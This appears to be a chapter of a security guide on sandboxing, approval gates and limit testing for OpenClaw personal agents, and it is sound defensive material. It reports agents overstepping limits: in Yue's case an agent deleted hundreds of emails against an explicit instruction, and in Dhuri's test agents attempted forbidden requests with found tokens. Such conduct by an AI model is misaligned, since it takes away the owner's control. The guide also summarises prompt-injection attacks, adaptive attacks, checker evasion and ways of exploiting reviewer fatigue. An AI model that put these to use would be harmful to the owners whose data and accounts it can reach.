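OpenClaw includes a sandbox, which is off by default. When the owner turns it on, the gateway still runs directly on the computer, and only the tools run in a container. When the model calls a tool to run a shell command or change a file, the gateway executes the call in the container and returns the result. The settings below are those of July 2026, shortly before version 2.0.

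The `mode` setting controls which sessions use the sandbox. The middle option, `non-main`, covers every session except the agent's main one, where the heartbeat runs by default. With this option, the example agent would fetch Moltbook's instructions in the main session and run the resulting commands directly on the computer, so its owner needs the `all` option.

The `scope` setting controls how many containers there are. By default, each agent has one, so a file the agent saves during a Moltbook visit is still there when it works on the owner's email. The `session` option creates a separate container for each session.

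The `workspaceAccess` setting controls the tools' access to the workspace, the folder where the agent keeps its memory files and heartbeat list. The default, `none`, gives the tools a separate folder instead. With `ro`, they can read the workspace but not change it, so the agent can't take notes there. With `rw`, they can read and change it, so a planted instruction can get the agent to rewrite the heartbeat list from inside the container.

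Without a sandbox, the workspace is only the folder where the agent starts. OpenClaw has an optional setting that limits the file tools to that folder, but the setting does not restrict the shell.

The `network` setting matters most for the lethal trifecta. By default, the container has no network connection, so a shell command can read a file but cannot upload it. This also stops the Moltbook skill, which contacts the site through shell commands. If the owner connects the container to the internet to make the skill work, the agent can again upload files to any address, unless something else restricts its destinations.

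Even with the network off, data can leave by other routes. The sandboxed browser has its own container and network. Plugins run inside the gateway process, so a mail plugin can still send email.

*Docker Sandbox*, a guide to one OpenClaw setup, divides the agent's tools between two containers. The agent reads files in a container without network access. Commands that begin with `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, run in a second container that has internet access and a GitHub token. This access is much narrower than giving every command a connection, but `gh` can also publish files, so the owner still has to limit the token's permissions and keep private files out of the second container.

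The sandbox takes some work to set up. An owner who installed OpenClaw in the usual way has to build the container's image (a template of its files) before sandboxed tools will run. The default image lacks Node, which many skills need. Installing Node with OpenClaw's setup command requires a network connection, a writable file system and administrator rights inside the container, so the owner has to relax some of the sandbox's protections. Building an image that already contains Node is safer.

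The project's sandboxing guide, which dates from when the project was called Clawdbot, says the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary" but limits the damage "when the model does something dumb". That is a fair description, since the container shares a kernel with the host computer and the gateway, which has the most valuable credentials, runs outside it. Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that version 2.0 strengthened the sandboxing.

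### A flaw in the sandbox

The software that creates a sandbox can also have bugs. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24763* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, describes one in the code that ran commands in OpenClaw's Docker sandbox. The code built each command as text and did not safely handle PATH, an environment variable that tells the system where to look for programs. A logged-in user who could set environment variables could influence which commands ran in the container.

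INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24763* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. The developers fixed it in version 2026.1.29 and, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-24763* (2026), added tests to keep it from coming back. Two days after the entry appeared, an assessment attached to it listed no known exploitation.

The flaw affected commands inside the container, and the entry does not describe an escape to the computer. The possible damage therefore depended on which folders the owner had added and whether the container had a network connection. Owners who had never enabled the sandbox were not affected by this bug, but their agents were already running commands on the computer itself.

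### How owners undo a container

Most holes in a container come from its owner, who needs the agent to do something that the container prevents.

Mounting a folder makes it available inside the container. An owner who wants help with a few documents may mount the whole home directory because that is easier than choosing a folder. If the mount is writable, the agent can delete the original files. Mounting a single folder as read-only is usually enough. OpenClaw blocks mounts of system folders and common locations for credentials, such as the folder for SSH keys, which people use to log in to other computers. It also blocks most folders outside the workspace unless the owner changes a setting whose name starts with "dangerously".

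**Giving the agent the Docker socket** defeats the purpose of its container. Programs use this file to send commands to Docker, so an agent that can write to it can have Docker start a new container with the computer's whole disk mounted. OpenClaw warns against mounting the socket in an agent's sandbox. An owner who runs the gateway in a container for extra protection can still introduce the problem. If the gateway also has to create sandboxes for its tools, it needs the socket, so someone who takes over the gateway can take over the computer.

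OpenClaw's `elevated` setting runs chosen commands outside the sandbox, on the host computer, even when the sandbox is on. Another setting, off by default, lets a sandboxed agent control the host's browser and use any accounts signed in there. Owners tend to need these exceptions for the most useful tasks, such as working with the host's applications.

A container around the tools does not protect a gateway that strangers can reach over the internet. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but some owners open it to the internet so that they can use it from elsewhere. O'Reilly, who found the exposed control panels, told Krebs on Security (2026) that a cursory search turned up hundreds of such servers. An intruder could read the agent's history and hide or rewrite messages before the owner saw them.

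Docker can cause this exposure by accident. When a container publishes a port, its traffic goes through Docker's own forwarding rules, so the port may still be open even if the owner has blocked it with `ufw`, a common Linux firewall tool. OpenClaw recommends scanning the server from outside to check.

### Two stricter wrappers

NemoClaw, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and nono, an open-source tool, put OpenClaw itself behind a boundary instead of just its tools.

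NemoClaw combines a container with Landlock. According to NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH* (2026), the agent runs as a user without administrator rights and can write only to `/sandbox`, `/tmp` and `/dev/null`, a device that discards whatever is written to it. The main system folders are read-only. NemoClaw sets these limits when it creates the sandbox, and the agent cannot change them while it runs, so a planted instruction to relax them would fail even if the model followed it.

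nono uses a kernel sandbox without a container, through Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on a Mac. It has a ready-made profile for OpenClaw, so the owner doesn't have to build an image or write the rules. On an ordinary Ubuntu system, an OpenClaw agent can list the home directory and the folder of SSH keys. When the owner starts OpenClaw through nono, the kernel answers the same requests with "permission denied". A running agent cannot widen its permissions. The limits apply only to programs started through nono, so a gateway that starts automatically with the computer needs the wrapper too. Network limits are optional.

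If an attacker exploits a bug in the gateway or installs a malicious plugin, these wrappers still restrict what the attacker's code can reach, which OpenClaw's own sandbox does not. But a wrapper may put the gateway's credentials inside the same boundary as the agent's shell, whereas OpenClaw's sandbox keeps them apart. A key broker outside the wrapper would solve this by leaving only placeholder credentials inside.

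### The dedicated Mac Mini

Some owners buy a Mac Mini, Apple's small desktop computer, just to run an agent. 1Password's customer used one this way. Suppose the example agent's owner also moves the agent to one, but connects it to the same mailbox, calendar and Moltbook account as before.

| Possible harm | On the main computer | On the Mac Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the owner's documents | Yes | Only copies on the Mini |
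| Stealing passwords saved in the owner's browser | Yes | Only if the owner also saved them on the Mini |
| Forwarding a password-reset email | Yes | Yes |
| Emailing a false invoice to the owner's contacts | Yes | Yes |
| Publishing calendar entries on Moltbook | Yes | Yes |

The move greatly reduces the damage from a bad shell command. If the agent wipes the disk, the owner reinstalls the Mini and loses the agent's notes. But the agent still has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The attack with the forwarded password-reset link still works, because it doesn't require any files from the main computer.

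A 1Password customer ran an agent on a separate Mac Mini and set up separate accounts for it. The accounts did more than the Mini to limit the private data an attacker could steal.

The owner can also accidentally reconnect the two computers. If the owner signs the Mini in to their personal Apple account and turns on iCloud Drive, documents from the main computer appear on the Mini, and a file deleted on one disappears from the other. OpenClaw advises against signing in to personal Apple or Google accounts on a dedicated machine that runs a company agent, and the same advice suits a home agent.

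OpenClaw can also pair the gateway with another Mac as a "node", which lets the agent use that Mac's applications. The documentation describes this as remote code execution on the paired computer. If the owner pairs their main Mac with the Mini and leaves command execution on its default settings, the agent can run commands on the main Mac without asking. The Mini can usually also reach shared drives and other devices on the home network, so a guest network is a better place for it.

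OpenAI's consumer agents have a similar arrangement. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that each agent has its own computer but works across the apps its user connects. OpenAI adds a separate check before the agents act, a protection that a spare computer doesn't provide.

### How OpenAI runs persistent agents

In November 2026, OpenAI said it runs persistent agents like OpenClaw inside the company by combining trusted control-plane services, the Codex sandbox, auto-review, agent identity and observability. A control plane is the part of a system that manages the agents and their permissions, rather than the part where they do their work. Observability means keeping records detailed enough to show what an agent did.

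These measures apply to agents that have a lot of access. Lin (2026) reports in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that OpenAI runs OpenClaw agents with full access to codebases and plugins. One of them, Androidclaw, can trace a fault in an app, write a fix and merge it into the product's code. OpenAI has accepted that a useful agent needs broad permissions for its job, and relies on several layers of protection to contain mistakes.

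The Codex sandbox is the easiest part for one person to copy. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it limits file and network access on macOS, Linux and Windows. The `codex sandbox` command applies the same limits to other programs, such as an MCP server, which supplies a model with tools. A hobbyist could use it to contain a single tool they don't fully trust.

Codex's default limits suit programming better than personal assistance. They let the agent read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands, but most network requests need approval. The owner of a personal agent should also restrict what it can read, because the files may include tax returns and saved messages.

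Auto-review sends actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary to a second agent for approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The sandbox therefore keeps the amount of review manageable. An agent that mostly sends email and posts on a forum would cross the boundary far more often, because those actions take place outside the sandbox.

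A hobbyist can give the agent its own identity by setting up separate accounts for it. For observability, OpenClaw already saves transcripts on the gateway's disk, where a sandboxed shell cannot alter them unless the owner has mounted that folder in the sandbox. Reading them is harder. A company can assign staff to do it, but a hobbyist may look only after something has gone wrong.

A hobbyist can also run a whole platform of this kind at home. OpenClaw Enterprise began at OpenAI, which donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation. It combines sandboxing, model-based review and detailed permissions with hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted work. It is free, and one person can start it on a single computer with Docker's standard tools. But in September Lin described it as ready for internal pilots, with version 1.0 due later in the year, so a hobbyist who adopted it then would also have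 had to maintain unfinished security software.

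## Asking the owner before consequential actions

Isolation and narrow credentials limit which actions an agent can take, but they do not stop it from misusing a permitted action, such as sending an email. For such actions, the owner can add a confirmation gate, which, unlike an instruction to ask first, holds the action until a person or a separate checker approves it.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her real email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent deleted hundreds of emails. Her screenshots, described by Krebs on Security, show her ordering it to stop by instant message. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she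 ran to the Mac Mini hosting it and killed its processes.

The same instructions had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. By Yue's own account, which she considered incomplete, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces older parts with a shorter version. Yue said her instruction was lost in this step. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one.

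The story became exaggerated as it spread. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a speaker at a technology conference who said the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

Afterwards the agent apologised and wrote a "hard rule" into its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting. The rule is in a file, so compaction won't erase it, but it is still only text that the model might not follow.

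### Requests and enforced gates

With an enforced gate, the model can send a request to delete an email, but the software holds the request until someone approves it. Compaction cannot remove the gate because the gate is not part of the model's text. OpenClaw calls instructions in the prompt "soft guidance only" and relies on tool policy, command approvals, sandboxing and allow-lists for hard limits. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where instructions influence what the model tries to do but only the permission rules change what the program allows.

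*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared written rules with a software gate in an experiment with coding agents. Some agents received a 278-word rules file, and the gate stood between the agents and a mock online service. In 90 steps behind the gate, agents attempted five forbidden requests, three without the rules file and two with it. The gate blocked all five.

This is weak evidence about the file. One agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, made all five attempts, and because of a mistake in the script, Dhuri never tested the rules file on the mock service without the gate. The file may have had some effect, because in all five runs without it OpenCode used an access token it had found, while with the file it tried once and the gate stopped it. An owner can reasonably write such rules in addition to setting up a gate, but shouldn't rely on them in place of one.

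### How OpenClaw holds a command

In `ask` mode, OpenClaw holds any shell command that is not on the allow-list and sends the owner a card to allow it once, always allow it or deny it. According to OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, these cards can go to Telegram, Slack or iMessage. After the owner approves, OpenClaw checks that the command, folder and program still match the card. It also refuses to run a script that has changed in the meantime, because an agent could otherwise get approval for a harmless script and rewrite it before it runs.

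The gate covers shell commands, so it would not have caught deletions that Yue's agent made through a separate mail tool. An owner who wants a gate on email needs a mail tool that requests approval itself, or a mail program that the agent can use only through the shell. Alternatively, the owner can give the agent a login that cannot delete or send mail.

A careless allow-list can also let the agent act without asking. If the owner lists `python3` without restricting its arguments, the agent can run almost any program it writes. The `strictInlineEval` setting, which is off by default, catches code typed directly into such a command. Choosing "Always allow" for an ordinary shell command covers only that exact command. But when OpenClaw runs OpenAI's Codex, it can cover an MCP server's tool with any arguments, so choosing it for a "send email" tool can approve every future email to any recipient.

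OpenClaw sends approval requests from scheduled jobs only to its own apps and control panel, or to other software that handles approvals, and never to chat apps. If none of these is connected, it denies the request immediately, so an owner who uses only Telegram would later find that the job had failed.

An agent that controls the screen might approve its own request. OpenClaw hides its Mac approval window from the agent's screenshots and blocks its built-in mouse and keyboard control while a request is waiting. These protections do not cover browser automation, so approving requests on a different device, such as a phone, is safer.

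### Which actions to gate

An action needs a gate if the owner can't easily undo it, if it affects someone else, or if it gives the agent more power later. Reading the calendar meets none of these conditions. Five kinds of action meet at least one:

| Action | Why it needs a gate | What the owner needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email, invitation or post | Nobody can recall it, and it may carry private data | Every recipient's full address, the complete text and any attachments |
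| Deleting | The original may be gone for good | The number of items, a list of them, and whether they go to the bin or disappear |
| Paying | The money may not come back | The exact amount, the payee, and whether the payment repeats |
| Installing a skill or program | It can use whatever access the agent has | The source, the version and the permissions it will have |
| Changing the agent's own settings | It can weaken every other limit | The old and new values, and what the change permits |

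*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of restriction in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It worked on sensitive sites such as email only while the user watched, and it declined some high-risk tasks.

Hobbyists, too, are often better off blocking an action than requiring approval for it. For example, an agent without a payment card needs no approval step for payments. OpenClaw already blocks the agent's `gateway` tool from changing the command approval settings, even if the owner would agree to the change.

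### What an approval prompt must show

An owner can approve a harmful action because the approval prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an owner who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. An instruction planted in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The owner has already approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the prompt shows that the file contains the raw rows.

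Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's original instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
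| The original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information, which the last version only reorganised. For the invoices, that version stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either version.

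Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, and they had reason to be suspicious because half of the requests they saw were harmful. That prompt also took about twice as long to read as the short one. An owner can spend that time on a few requests a day, but probably not on every command.

Commands are especially hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but its effect depends on the script's contents.

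OpenClaw's cards can state some consequences in plain language. An email card might say that the message goes to three people outside the owner's organisation and list their addresses, and a payment card can show the amount and payee. The tool that requests approval has to supply these facts, because OpenClaw does not work them out from the command. The email summary shows where a message is going but not what it contains. If the example agent is about to send the dental practice an insurance number by mistake, the recipient will look right, and the owner can catch the error only by reading the message.

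### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

People also stop reading prompts when they see too many. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. To test whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic used a research company to hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

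Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

The testers would have added almost nothing to the checker, because they refused only six commands that it allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%) and missed the other 110.

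Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making the checker the default, so it had an interest in the result. But a fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain without fatigue, and it agrees with other evidence. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request. In the model, sending more requests can make the outcome less safe, because the reviewer has less attention left for the dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by making an agent send many harmless requests before a dangerous one. The Singapore Consensus notes that Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks of this kind.

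### From a coding test to an owner's phone

The testers had little reason to worry about a bad command. They were working in a study environment with none of their own files at risk, and were probably keen to finish. An owner asked to approve deleting family photos has much more at stake and would recognise the folder names. On the other hand, the testers were professionals who knew that someone was evaluating them. An owner may get the request hours after setting the task, while standing in a supermarket queue, on a screen too small to show the whole message.

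*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for everyday tasks. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions, including handling email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading recent bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

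This is far above 13.6%, but the sessions lasted about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the requests were out of bounds. People can stay alert more easily under those conditions than over months in which nearly every request is fine. The decline probably also occurs among owners answering requests on their phones, though the percentage in Anthropic's study probably doesn't apply to them. Neither study followed people using agents on their own accounts.

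Yan also tested two ways to reduce the number of prompts. In one, a model allowed eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the user. The ten included all seven excessive actions, but users approved those 46% of the time. A checker that refers doubtful cases to a person therefore still depends on that person to reject the excessive ones.

In the other group, people set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. This group blocked 97 of 245 excessive actions, or about 40%, the worst result of the three. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

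Choosing "ask" postpones the decision until the owner is busier and the agent has already proposed something plausible, so it is less cautious than it feels. The "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they applied to.

### How an automatic checker decides

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could neither inspect nor control. Anthropic has explained its own reviewer in more detail than most companies have.

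In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model evaluates each risky action before it runs. This checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the checker to approve a bad action. It also removes tool results, where planted instructions usually arrive. If a web page contains an instruction to upload a password file and the agent tries to follow it, the checker receives an upload call that the user did not request, without the text of the page.

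The checker's quick first pass either allows an action or flags it, and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower second pass reasons about the case. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of them, and the two together blocked 0.4%. A separate scan looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads and adds a warning to the agent's context if it finds any.

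When the checker blocks something, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a screen and can't ask, it stops.

OpenClaw's `auto` mode has a similar reviewer for shell commands that are not on the allow-list. It receives the command, the folder, the names of environment variables and an analysis of the command's structure. The published list of inputs does not include the owner's request, so the reviewer can judge whether a command looks dangerous but not whether the owner wanted it. Anthropic tried a version of its checker that received only tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

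According to OpenClaw, the reviewer can approve a low- or medium-risk command once, deny it and give the agent a reason, or ask the owner. It also asks the owner when the review fails and after three denials in a row. The owner can choose a stronger model for the reviewer than for the agent.

### How often checkers miss

Anthropic asked Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the checker, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret, and the checker improved on those too, so it had not simply learned the examples.

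The checker did worse on mistakes that agents made on their own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent going further than the user wanted. In these misses, it usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Yue's case was similar, since there was no attacker and the question was what she had authorised.

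A checker also can't block actions that are never sent to it. Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside its project folder without a review. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in a test of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, 81% of the actions that should have been blocked went through, many of them as file edits.

The best result was against prompt injection, where none of Trajectory Labs' 720 attacks succeeded. The checker contributed only a little to this result, because the attacks had been tuned to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and succeeded against the newer Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average even with auto mode off. A checker made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where Codex's automatic review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

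In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the checker is better than asking people to approve every few steps. He objects to the 11% of dangerous commands it allowed, because a persistent attacker can look for one of those. He would rather run agents that lack the data and tools to do harm. A security researcher later showed that an attacker could get past auto mode.

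Anthropic does not recommend replacing careful human review with the checker when the stakes are high. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but its published tests cover only Claude Code. How well the checker judges a command to delete a database may not show how well it judges an email to a dentist.

### How many gates the example agent needs

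Three gates are enough for the example agent, provided that the owner rules out some actions entirely:

- **Sending anything to another person.** The owner reads the recipient and the full text each time, and never chooses "always allow".
- **Running a command that is not on the allow-list.** This includes installing software. OpenClaw's `auto` mode can handle the routine cases and pass the rest to the owner.
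- **Moving more than ten emails to the bin at once.** The owner sees the list first. Smaller mistakes are easy to reverse.

The agent should have no means of making payments, permanently deleting anything or changing its own settings. These actions are rare enough for the owner to do by hand, and banning them avoids the risk that the owner will start approving requests without reading them. If the work is split between two agents, forum posts don't need the owner's approval as long as the agent making them has no access to private data.

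There are only three gates because the owner's attention is limited. If the agent sends three emails a day and triggers each of the other two gates once a week, the owner gets 23 requests a week. OpenClaw's heartbeat runs 48 times a day by default, so even one request per heartbeat would produce 336 a week. Few people would read them all, and they could miss an important request because it would look like the others.

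The owner should keep approving each email before it is sent, even if a good automated checker becomes available. A checker may notice that a message contains an insurance number, but the owner knows whether the dentist already has it. The drafts-only version of the agent already requires this approval, since the owner sends every message. Approval requests that arrive at night can wait until morning, as long as the software treats silence as a refusal.

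On longer jobs, it also matters when the agent asks. In an experiment reported in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised agents through multi-step tasks. Confirming at points along the way reduced the time to finish by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. When the example agent clears out an old mailbox, the owner could approve the first 20 emails, see whether the agent has understood the job, and then approve larger batches.

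An approval step doesn't help once the owner has approved the wrong action, so the owner also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the model reading a message. Yue sent her orders to stop to the same agent that had lost her first instruction. An owner can instead, for example, revoke the agent's access to Gmail from a phone.

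## Testing whether the limits hold

A limit can fail because of a mistyped setting, a second route to the same file or a tool that the setting doesn't cover. An owner can test most limits in a few minutes, without knowing how to attack anything, by asking the agent to do something it should be unable to do and checking whether it succeeds.

### Checks an owner can run

The test material should be harmless, such as the owner's second email address or a text file containing a made-up sentence. The setting names below are OpenClaw's as of May 2026.

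| Check | Expected result | Where to look if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Save a file outside the agent's workspace, then ask the agent to open it with its file tool and with the shell | An error both times | `tools.fs.workspaceOnly` for the file tool; sandbox mode and mounted folders for the shell |
| Ask the agent to email an address it should not write to | No email arrives, or an approval request comes first | The mail login's permissions and the mail tool's approval setting |
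| Ask it to fetch a web page with a shell command from a site that is not on the allow-list | The connection fails | The container's network setting and any firewall rules |
| Ask for a harmless command that is not on the allow-list, and ignore the approval request | The command never runs | `tools.exec.security` and `tools.exec.ask` |
| Message the agent from an account it does not know | A pairing code and no other reply | `dmPolicy` and the list of permitted senders |
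| Put a made-up phrase in a private calendar entry, and search for it a week later in sent mail and the agent's Moltbook posts | No matches | Every tool that can send or post |
| Withdraw the agent's access to Gmail, then ask for the newest email | The request fails | Other logins, app passwords and mail stored on the computer |

If the agent replies that it can't open the file, that isn't enough evidence that the limit works, because the model may have declined without trying. The owner should explain that this is a test, ask the agent to make the attempt, and look in the transcript for an error from the tool. Running the same command by hand inside the container removes the model from the test. It also helps to try a permitted version first. If the agent can't open a file inside its workspace, the tool is broken and the test can't show whether the limit works.

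Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* that OpenClaw could reach files outside its workspace through a link placed in the workspace, so the owner should repeat the file check with such a link. In other tests, the agent printed a full private key in its reply. An owner can test for this with a file containing a made-up password. If the agent prints the password, real passwords should not be in any folder it can read.

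Finding the made-up marker phrase outside is strong evidence of a leak. Not finding it is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because a search for the phrase would miss a summary or a translation. If the phrase turns up, the owner should stop the gateway, replace every key the agent could read and use the transcripts to find how it got out. A second marker, placed in a Moltbook post that the forum agent will read, tests whether forum content reaches the assistant. It should not appear in the assistant's memory files or conversations.

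Revoking a key also tests the inventory, by showing what depended on that key and what still has access some other way. OpenClaw's instructions for changing the gateway's own password are to set a new one, restart, update the devices that connect, and confirm that the old one fails.

### Refusals and enforced limits

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw against 47 attack scenarios with six different models. The agent resisted between 17% and 83% of the attacks, depending on the model. The agent software was the same each time, so the protection came mostly from what each model refused to do.

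Attempts to leave the agent's folder were the hardest to stop; on average, only 17% were resisted. But the "sandbox" in these baseline tests was a designated folder, and the software recorded attempts to leave it without blocking them. The result is therefore weak evidence about OpenClaw's container. It still shows the risk when an owner assumes an agent can't leave the folder it starts in.

Shan and colleagues then added a layer that checked each tool call against an allow-list and 35 detection rules, separately judged its intent, and asked a person about high-risk actions. The best configuration resisted 92% of the attacks and the worst only 19%. An owner who adds such a layer still needs to test it with the model the agent uses.

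### Why a low attack success rate is weak comfort

An owner can email the agent a planted instruction to see whether it obeys. This may expose a problem, but the owner learns little if the agent ignores the message, because an attacker can try again.

In Cheng and Tsao's experiment, attacks on an undefended OpenClaw agent succeeded 2.83% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is 0.9717ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 25% after 10 attempts, 51% after 25 and 94% after 100.

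To keep the chance of a successful attack below 5% over 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence would take nearly 6,000 attempts without a single success. No hobbyist will run that many, so it makes more sense to test fixed limits, such as a container without a network connection, which blocks every network request for the same reason, however many are made.

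But real attempts are not independent, so the chance of success in 100 attempts could be far below 94%, or above it. The 2.83% success rate is an average over 22,899 different texts. If a few of them worked every time and the rest never did, an attacker who sent one useless text 100 times would never succeed, while one who already knew which texts worked would need only one attempt.

Skilled attackers are closer to the second case. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reran a sample of the successful attacks from the 272,000-attempt contest. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the model they had originally beaten. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only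 small changes of wording.

OpenClaw is free, so an attacker can install a copy with a popular model and practise on it for days. The owner's agent would then receive only the message that worked.

An average can also hide weaknesses in particular scenarios. Opus 4.5 resisted attacks best in the contest, but at least one attack succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Unlike most real attackers, the contestants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

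### Adaptive attacks on published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the study of 12 published defences that Willison described. A program adapted attacks to the defences by proposing versions of an attack, scoring the results and using the best versions to write the next round. More than 500 people also competed to beat defences by hand.

Two of the defences changed the prompt to draw the model's attention to the user's task. They let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but more than 95% of the adapted ones. A model trained to ignore planted instructions let through 2% of the standard attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. Adapted attacks got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers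 together succeeded in all of them.

Many of the original tests reused fixed collections of known attacks, so a defence could do well by handling those examples and still fail against a new one.

The study used models that are now old and gave attackers generous computing power, so it does not give a success rate for a current agent. It is also not evidence against containers or scoped credentials, because all 12 defences tried to make a model behave better or to detect bad text, and none worked by taking away a permission.

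### What tests of 2026 models show

Many newer models resist fixed attacks well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, covers 11 models that anyone can download. Each test included a planted message, written as if it came from the user, with a request to do the attacker's task first. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 carried out that task in at most 0.2% of runs, but Inkling 1T did so in 43% of runs on one benchmark and 45% on another.

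A short instruction to treat outside text as data reduced Inkling's rates to 1% and 5%. The instruction is worth adding because it takes almost no effort, but the test used the same fixed attack message, and Nasr and colleagues beat other defences that relied on the wording of the prompt. Reflection warns that a score of 0% means only that it observed no successful attacks.

Results also depend on the test. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average. The rate was 41.9% for a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are cheaper models that an owner might choose for a heartbeat that runs 48 times a day. Haiku completed 75.0% of its tasks normally but only 52.6% under attack, so an attack that fails to take over an agent can still stop it from completing its task.

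The measured success rate of attacks also depends on how runs are scored. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 attacked runs of DeepSeek's agent software. Two scoring methods gave similar rates of full success, 5.6% and 5.3%, but the rates were 7.6% and 12.6%, respectively, when partial compliance also counted.

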